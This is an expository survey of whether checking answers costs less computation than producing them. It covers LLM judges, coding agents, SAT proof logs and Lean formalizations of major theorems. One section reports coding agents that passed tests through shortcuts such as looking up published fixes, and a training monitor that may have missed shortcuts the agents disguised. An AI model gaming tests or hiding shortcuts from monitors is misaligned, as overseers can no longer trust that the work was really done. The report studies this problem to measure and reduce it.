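Learning to check also improved solving in the *Generative Verifiers* experiments, which suggests that the two skills are related. A long chain of thought contains many small checks, as the model tests an idea, finds a flaw and tries something else. A model that checks better can abandon bad ideas sooner and recognize a good one, so it uses its tokens more efficiently. Zhang, Guo and colleagues suggest an explanation of this kind. On this view, some of the benefit of long reasoning comes from the checking within it, and a solver's chain can be much longer than the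 calculation that leads to its final answer.

The experiment doesn't rule out simpler explanations for the gain. The model that learned to check first also had more training in total and saw many correct programs. Giving the other model the same amount of extra training on the same programs, without asking for verdicts, would show how much of the gain comes from learning to check.

After training, a check took about 10,000 tokens on average, around a seventh of what the model used to solve a problem. A judge that is sometimes wrong can therefore reason for much less time than the solver, at least when it has the finished program. The solver has to search for a method as well as carry it out, so the difference in length doesn't show that the check skips any calculation the program requires.

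Imperfect checks also add computation. In the full system, 16 copies of the model work in parallel, and each writes a program, then checks and revises it for up to 16 rounds. The program with the most favorable verdicts becomes the answer. This system solved as many problems as the underlying model would with 16 attempts and a perfect judge to choose among them, but it used 7.6 million tokens per problem. Sixteen attempts at 70,000 tokens each would take about 1.1 million, so matching that result without a perfect judge took roughly seven times as many tokens, even though the system could revise its programs.

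## Comparisons of solving and checking across models and tasks

Language models that solve more problems also tend to judge answers more accurately. This pattern would be expected if a judge had to solve a problem to check an answer to it, but it could also have other explanations. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), which also appeared as *Beyond Solving*, makes the broadest comparison, covering 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. The models reasoned in writing both when solving and when judging.

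### Verifier gain

Accuracy is a poor guide to how useful a judge is. If a solver is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts everything is also right 90% of the time, but it filters out nothing. Lu and colleagues therefore use a measure they call verifier gain:

verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Suppose a solver is right half the time, and the judge accepts 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 45 correct ones and 15 wrong ones. Precision is therefore 75%, a gain of 25 percentage points over the solver's 50% accuracy. If the solver keeps trying until the judge accepts an answer, its accuracy rises by about that much.

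Lu and colleagues tested verifier gain on 144 pairs of solvers and judges. It predicted the actual improvement well when the solver had up to ten attempts, and less well with three. The measure ignores the computation used for judging. When little computation is available, a simple vote among unchecked answers can therefore be the better choice.

The same arithmetic matters for studies that compare a model's accuracy at solving and checking. Pandit and colleagues found higher accuracy for checking, while *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that accuracy is often higher for solving. Neither result shows which task is harder. For example, a model that solves 90% of problems might, when judging its own answers, correctly label 80% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. It would be less accurate at checking than at solving, but 97% of the answers it accepted would be correct.

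### Judging one's own answers

The study included 21 models that had been through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and often to reason. Among these models, better solvers were more accurate judges, but they gained no more than weaker solvers from judging their own answers. Better solvers accepted more of their own wrong answers, and more of the wrong answers from other models in their family. Gains were largest when the solver and the judge came from different families.

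Lu and colleagues found that judges accept more wrong answers when the solver's solutions resemble their own. They also suggest that strong models already check their work while solving, which leaves fewer errors for a second check to find. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model can write these phrases without checking anything, so the counts don't show that it checked its work.

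Under either explanation, a small gain from self-checking is weak evidence of how much computation a check requires. A judge that shares the solver's misconception can reason for a long time and still accept the mistake.

### Which tasks gain most

Gains were largest for Sudoku, 3SAT (finding true/false values that satisfy a logical formula), and the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and AIME. They were smaller for matrix multiplication and for questions about science, social science and common sense. Lu and colleagues note that Sudoku and 3SAT are in theory hard to solve and easy to check, and that answering the knowledge questions requires the same knowledge as checking the answers.

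The theory explains less than it seems to, because it concerns large problems and these were small. The formulas had at most eight variables, which allow only 256 assignments, and the Sudoku grids had 12 empty cells. Freivalds' test is a shortcut for checking a matrix product, although Lu and colleagues write that there is none. It would hardly have helped here, because for matrices with four rows one trial takes about 48 steps, compared with 64 multiplications for computing the product, and it can miss an error.

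The difference between mathematics and knowledge questions may come partly from the form of the answers. Suppose a judge solves each problem from scratch and accepts the proposed answer only if it matches, so checking is exactly as hard as solving. Solver and judge are each right 60% of the time, independently. If the answer can be any number, two wrong answers rarely match, so nearly everything the judge accepts is correct and the gain is close to 40 points. With four options, two wrong answers match a third of the time, and the gain falls to 27 points. The knowledge benchmarks are multiple choice in their standard form, unlike GSM8K and AIME. Answer format doesn't explain the small gain for matrix products, which contain 16 numbers.

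### Difficulty, solver strength and judge strength

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) separately measured how often judges accept correct solutions and how often they reject wrong ones. They used 15 models as both solvers and judges, and rated each problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it.

The true positive rate rose steadily as problems became easier, while the true negative rate showed no clear trend. This could happen if judges solve the problem themselves, because on hard problems they get a wrong answer and reject the correct one. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with the same five colors of ball. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random one back. The bags end up matching with probability 1/3, since two of the six balls Bob chooses from have the right color. GPT-4o, acting as judge, calculated 1/5 and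 rejected a correct solution.

Judges did worse than chance on some hard logic questions, which is also consistent with this strategy. With three options, a judge that always picks a wrong one rejects every correct answer and, assuming the wrong answers are evenly spread, accepts half of them. Its balanced accuracy is then 25%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Zhou and colleagues found that the solver's strength mainly affected the true negative rate, which is the share of wrong solutions that the verifier rejects. On the same mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B.

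One problem asks for the probability that two numbers, each chosen at random from the first six primes, have an even sum, which is 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but then added up all of them, including the odd sums, and got 100%. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, detected the contradiction and worked out the right answer. GPT-4o left out the case where both numbers are 2, but its later steps were consistent, and the same judge accepted its answer of 25/36. The judge could solve the problem, and finding the missing case takes a single addition, so a shortage of serial computation probably doesn't explain this failure.

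A judge's own solving ability mattered most on problems of medium difficulty, where balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with it. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%. Two judges that reasoned for longer were also better at rejecting wrong answers when the problem was easier, but they too were worse at catching strong solvers' errors.

### A checker with the answer key

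*Probing Structural Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models with Algebraic Trapdoors* (Rivin, 2026) reports a far larger gap between solving and checking. Each problem gives a few integer matrices and asks about the set of all matrices that can be produced by multiplying them and their inverses. Both models answered two of the problems correctly, with Gemini taking about 30 seconds and GPT taking 14 and 16 minutes. On a third, Gemini failed with an internal error within minutes, and GPT reasoned for 152 minutes before answering that it didn't know. Rivin's checker takes at most a millisecond per problem.

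The checker is fast because it has information that the solver lacks. Rivin builds each problem from a chosen modulus N and a known group of matrices K, then disguises the matrices by repeatedly multiplying them. Anyone who knows N and K can compute the answer from a formula. The maker of a time-lock puzzle has the same kind of advantage, from knowing the factors of the puzzle's modulus. The ratio of 30 seconds or more to a millisecond measures how much the secret helps, not how quickly a judge without it could check an answer.

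GPT's long attempt gives some idea of what that judge would face. The third problem asks for the index, which measures how much smaller the collection is than a standard one. GPT worked out that N was 1009 and computed a candidate using the formula that gives the correct 23-digit answer. But the formula applies only if the collection contains certain matrices, and GPT couldn't prove that it did. Nobody knows whether any algorithm can decide such questions in general. So without the secret, confirming the answer was harder than producing it.

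An answer key can also be wrong. Rivin's key gave 6 for a simpler control problem, and GPT's answer of 12 revealed the mistake. The evidence is a few attempts by two models. Their times on the same problem differed by a factor of about 30, so the times depend heavily on the method each model chose.

### Coding agents

Coding agents are models that write and run software with little supervision. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team argues that checking these agents' work has become harder than generating it. One reason is that people rarely state everything they want from a program and may notice an omission only when they see the result, so tests and judges capture only part of what they want. Another is that training rewards an agent for passing the check, so the agent learns to exploit any difference between the check and the real goal.

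The team reports that some agents passed tests by taking shortcuts, such as looking up the published fix. They added a monitor that examined each agent's actions during training and penalized shortcuts. On three benchmarks, the average share of tasks that agents passed with a shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share they passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The ordinary pass rate, which counts both, fell from about 69% to 61%. The same monitor counted the shortcuts, so the final figures may omit some that agents had learned to disguise.

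For larger projects, the team had a model inspect complete programs and choose the best of up to four. Depending on its instructions, it agreed with the original test suite on 58% to 67% of tasks. Some early versions read the code without running it, or repaired the program before judging it. Improving the instructions helped, but the most detailed set did worse than a shorter one.

These results show that checks of software are unreliable, but they don't measure whether checking software takes more computation than writing it. The problems the team describes come mainly from agents that exploit weak tests and from unclear goals, and longer reasoning can't recover a requirement the user never mentioned.

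Checkers also often fail to accept the full range of valid solutions. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write programs that check solutions to 222 tasks, which involved coding, using tools or changing records. The programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. In the data they analyzed, at least 88% of each model's false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to a task. One such program rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted actions left out a harmless lookup.

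Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort hardly changed the sum of the two rates, which rose by 0.5 points in one software setup and fell by 1.3 in another. But at high effort, the model used up its allowance of 20 trial runs much more often (in the first setup, on 77 of 127 tasks instead of 4), which may have hidden some of the benefit of longer reasoning.

### Recognizing and recalling facts

Some gaps between solving and checking come from difficulty with recall rather than from long calculations. A person may fail to recall a name but recognize it at once. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found the same in language models. They distinguish these factual gaps from computational gaps, as in Sudoku, and aesthetic gaps, as when a reader recognizes good prose but can't write it.

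One study trained eight models on 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognize the right answer before they could produce it. When they were then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers declined much faster than their ability to recognize them. Each question was about a single fact, so there was no chain of steps for a checker to skip.

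When the training text changed to give a new answer, the models began producing it but often accepted both the old and new answers. The text never stated that the old answer was now wrong, so the models lacked information that a longer chain of thought would not supply.

Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. The models could neither produce nor recognize the answer for obscure facts. They could recognize but not produce it for better-documented facts, and could do both for the best-documented ones. This is compatible with the small gains that Lu and colleagues found for knowledge questions, because multiple-choice questions include the correct answer among the options, so solving them partly involves recognition.

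### What a correlation can show

A correlation across models doesn't show that checking requires the ability to solve, because larger models with more training are likely to be better at both. Comparing one model's results across problems avoids this confound. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) reports that two models were much more likely to find the first error in a solution if they had solved the problem themselves. But some problems may be easier both to solve and to check.

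Training experiments give more direct evidence that checking does not depend mainly on being able to solve the problem. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), training models to solve problems improved their checking only slightly and sometimes made it worse, while training them to check improved it greatly, even in small models.

Finding faults in programs also seems to depend on something besides solving ability. In *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025), models looked for inputs that would make faulty programs fail. Their success showed no clear relation to a problem's difficulty, even though models solve hard programming problems less often than easy ones.

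Some judges solve the problem first, as GPT-4o did with the colored balls. This may be the best method when the judge has only a short answer to check. When it also has a written solution, it may solve from scratch just out of habit, as some of Khalifa and colleagues' untrained judges seem to have done.

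## Recorded costs of finding and checking machine-verified proofs

Computer-checked mathematical proofs are among the few cases where people have recorded how long it took both to find an answer and to check it. The checker tests every step by fixed rules, so the outcome doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the argument. But the recorded times measure different things, so dividing one by another can give a misleading ratio.

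### Logs from SAT solvers

A SAT solver looks for true/false values that satisfy a logical formula. Such values are easy to check, but an answer that none exist is hard to check on its own, so modern solvers can also log the steps that led to it.

The formula is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of several conditions to hold. The log lists new clauses that the solver added and old ones that it deleted, and ends with a contradiction. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, give a small example with four variables and eight clauses, including these three:

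- a or b or not c
- b or c or not d
- a or c or d

The log first adds "not *a*". This is safe because any solution in which *a* is true would still be a solution if *a* were changed to false. The log then adds "*b*". To test this step, the checker assumes that *b* is false. With *a* and *b* false, the first clause forces *c* to be false, the second forces *d* to be false, and the third then fails. So *b* must be true. A similar test shows that no values of *c* and *d* work, so the formula has no solution.

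The solver had to choose which values to try, while the checker only follows consequences. But the checker still has to find the clauses to use at each step, because the log doesn't record which ones they are.

### The Pythagorean triples proof

Heule and his co-authors used such logs to settle a question about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 with a² + b² = c². They showed that 7824 is the largest n for which the numbers from 1 to n can be sorted into two groups without putting a whole triple in the same group. A computer can check a valid sorting of those 7824 numbers in a second, but the proof that no such sorting exists for the numbers from 1 to 7825 fills almost 200 terabytes.

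They divided the problem into a million cases, then divided each case further before solving it.

| Stage | Processor hours |
|---|---|
| Dividing the problem | 21,900 |
| Solving the resulting cases | 13,200 |
| Checking the logs | About 16,000 |

Checking therefore took a little less than half the work of finding the proof, but slightly more than the solving stage alone. The ratio depends on how well the solver searches. Heule and colleagues estimated that finding the proof would have taken 300,000 hours with the default method of dividing the problem.

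These figures measure total work, hardly any of which was serial. The million cases are independent, and each took on average about two minutes to solve and one minute to check. Solving them all at once would still require first dividing the problem into cases, which took about 1,000 seconds on one core. The large amount of checking is therefore not evidence that checking requires a long serial computation.

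The logs were too large to share, so Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte description of the cases, from which others can regenerate the logs. Regenerating them takes another 13,000 hours, so someone who starts from the smaller file needs about 29,000 hours to regenerate and check the proof, close to the 35,000 hours it took to find it.

### Adding hints to the log

A solver can save the checker from searching for the clauses each step needs by listing them in a hint. In the small example, the hint for "b" would list the three clauses above and "not a".

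Hints can reduce serial depth as well as work. Following forced values until a contradiction appears is P-complete in general, because one value may depend on a long chain of others. If the hint also gives the value that each clause forces, the checker can test every step in the chain at once.

The producer still has to find the clauses. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes adding this kind of detail to the Pythagorean triples proof. Regenerating the logs took 508 processor days. Converting them to the more detailed format took another 871 days and used a modified version of an ordinary log checker, so the producer did much of the work of an ordinary check. The conversion increased the logs' size from 175 to 389 terabytes.

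The final check still took 2,608 processor days, about four times as long as the original one. The checker had itself been proved correct, and most of its data structures came from code generated automatically from that proof, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hints. The checker used at most 67 megabytes of memory, compared with up to 1.59 gigabytes for the conversion program. Confirming that the million cases covered every possibility took 12 minutes.

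### Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its design relies on a small trusted program, the kernel, to check proofs that may come from an untrusted source (Freer and Subramanian, *Lean*, 2026). A Lean file can also contain instructions such as "simplify this expression". Building the file carries out those instructions to produce a fully detailed proof, which the kernel then checks.

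Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a version of the proof in Lean in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, the agents produced about six billion tokens and 13 million lines of code.

The accompanying timeline, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, includes Claude's assessment that a complete build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 cores. Writing the proof took about 45 times as long as building it. Costs differ even more. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calculates that the tokens would cost $300,000 at the list price of a similar model, while renting a 96-core machine for six hours would usually cost less than $100.

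The kernel's share of the build is harder to estimate because Anthropic checked the whole proof with two kernels but does not report how long either took. In Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, the official kernel takes 33.7 minutes to check Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The independent kernel nanoda takes 16 minutes, and the fastest kernel takes 63 seconds. The Fermat proof has about six times as many lines as Mathlib and, according to The Next Web, takes nearly twenty times as long to build. Multiplying the official kernel's time by each of these factors gives a rough range of 3 to 11 hours for checking the Fermat proof.

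### Discovering a proof and writing it formally

The agents followed a later, simplified account of the finished proof, so the 11 days don't include the time spent discovering it. Wiles first presented his argument in 1993. Reviewers found a serious gap within months, and he needed about another year to repair it.

For someone who starts with the published paper, checking includes writing the proof in Lean, which takes 11 days of work by AI agents, as well as running the six-hour build. Someone who receives the Lean files only has to run the build.

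Writing a formal proof can involve a lot of checking before the final files exist, as it did for the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of finite systems of symmetries, and the original proof that the list of them is complete runs to about 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents to write the proof in Lean in 24 days. Most of the errors they found in the published arguments were minor, but 34 were noteworthy departures that they had to resolve.

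The Fermat agents also spent part of the 11 days checking one another. On the last day, one agent reviewed a false lemma and approved it. Another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only reasoned about. Lean would have rejected any proof of the lemma, but finding the error early kept agents from trying to write one.

*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) reports 43.1 million lines and 2.05 million declarations in the finished work, but no build or checking time. At the Fermat proof's rate per line, a build would take about 19 hours on the same 96-core machine, or about a thirtieth of the 24 days. This is only a guess, because the time per line varies widely. The Fermat proof takes about three times as long per line as Mathlib.

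### Checking theorems in parallel

A theorem in a large proof usually depends on earlier ones, which depend on others. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes a separate, partial formalization of the classification by a team that includes researchers at Tsinghua University. One of its main results rests on a network of 30,298 statements, but the longest chain of dependencies has only 458 levels. A checker could test an average of 66 statements at a time, even if it had to finish each level before starting the next.

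A proof can be checked without waiting for earlier levels, by assuming that the results it uses are true. The Fermat agents worked this way on Prove2Me, a platform designed for large collaborations (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The platform stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof. Ordinary Lean projects must rebuild everything that depends on a changed file, even if only a proof has changed, and Chen and colleagues identify this as a bottleneck when many agents work together.

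On Prove2Me, all 29,511 theorems in the Fermat proof can be checked in parallel, but a final test must confirm that no theorem's proof is circular. With enough processors, checking takes roughly as long as the slowest single theorem. Anthropic doesn't give that time, but some of the files set no limit on how much computation they may use.

Agents could write proofs in parallel for the same reason. They finished many proofs before the results those proofs relied on had been proved, so when an agent proved the last open statement, the rest of the proof was complete within seconds. But the agents had to decide which statements to prove, and they revised their plan when some turned out to be false or too difficult. A checker with the finished proof doesn't have to do this planning.

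In the Fermat build, production took days and checking took hours. This contradicts the strong form of the serial claim if that claim covers answers with complete working. The build is weaker evidence about long calculations without search, because much of the production time went into finding arguments that Lean would accept.

Lean doesn't remove the serial work from such calculations. A proof that five squarings of 5 modulo 3233 give 1123 can have the kernel calculate the result by doing the five squarings itself. For the MIT puzzle, a proof written this way would take at least as many steps to check as the original calculation, though many kernels could divide those steps and run them in parallel if the proof included intermediate values.

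### Confirming that the statement is right

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but the statement might not express what its author meant. Confirming that it does is a fourth task, separate from discovering the proof, writing it formally and running the checker.

| Cost | Pythagorean triples | Fermat's Last Theorem | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovering the proof | About 35,000 processor hours | More than 350 years from Fermat's note to Wiles's proof | Several decades, about 100 mathematicians |
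| Writing it formally | Included in the solving | 11 days, dozens of agents | 24 days, dozens of agents |
| Running the checker | About 16,000 processor hours | Just under 6 hours on 96 cores | Not stated |
| Confirming the statement | A 19-line program to read | A one-line statement to read | About 5,600 lines of definitions to read |

In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard gives an example of a wrong formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard leads a separate project to formalize the theorem. The short Lean version in his example looks right but is false because it uses a set of whole numbers that includes zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement, although no proof of it could pass.

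A formal statement that misstates the intended result is more dangerous if it is true, because it can then have a valid proof. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements were faithful to the original mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code, and Xena reports that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem.

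The effort of checking a statement doesn't depend on the length of its proof. The final statement of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only basic arithmetic, and Anthropic used a comparison tool to confirm that it matched a reference file that relies only on Mathlib. Any unusual definitions in the 13 million lines behind it can't weaken the result, because they don't appear in the final statement.

The statement of the classification is much harder to check because it must define every group on the list, including 26 exceptional ones, most of which are not yet in Mathlib. Readers could divide these definitions among themselves, so the checking need not be serial, but it requires expertise.

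Prove2Me limits this effort by asking people to approve only the main theorem, the definitions it uses and selected milestones. For reviewers who can't read Lean, an AI agent translates each formal statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the original, and the reviewer compares the translation with the original. Agents can add thousands of intermediate results without human review, because a proof of the main theorem must still pass the kernel's check.

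As of November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the classification's definitions of the exceptional groups. He considered the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement was right, since many mistakes in the list would have made the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. The proof would not reveal a mistake that left the theorem true.
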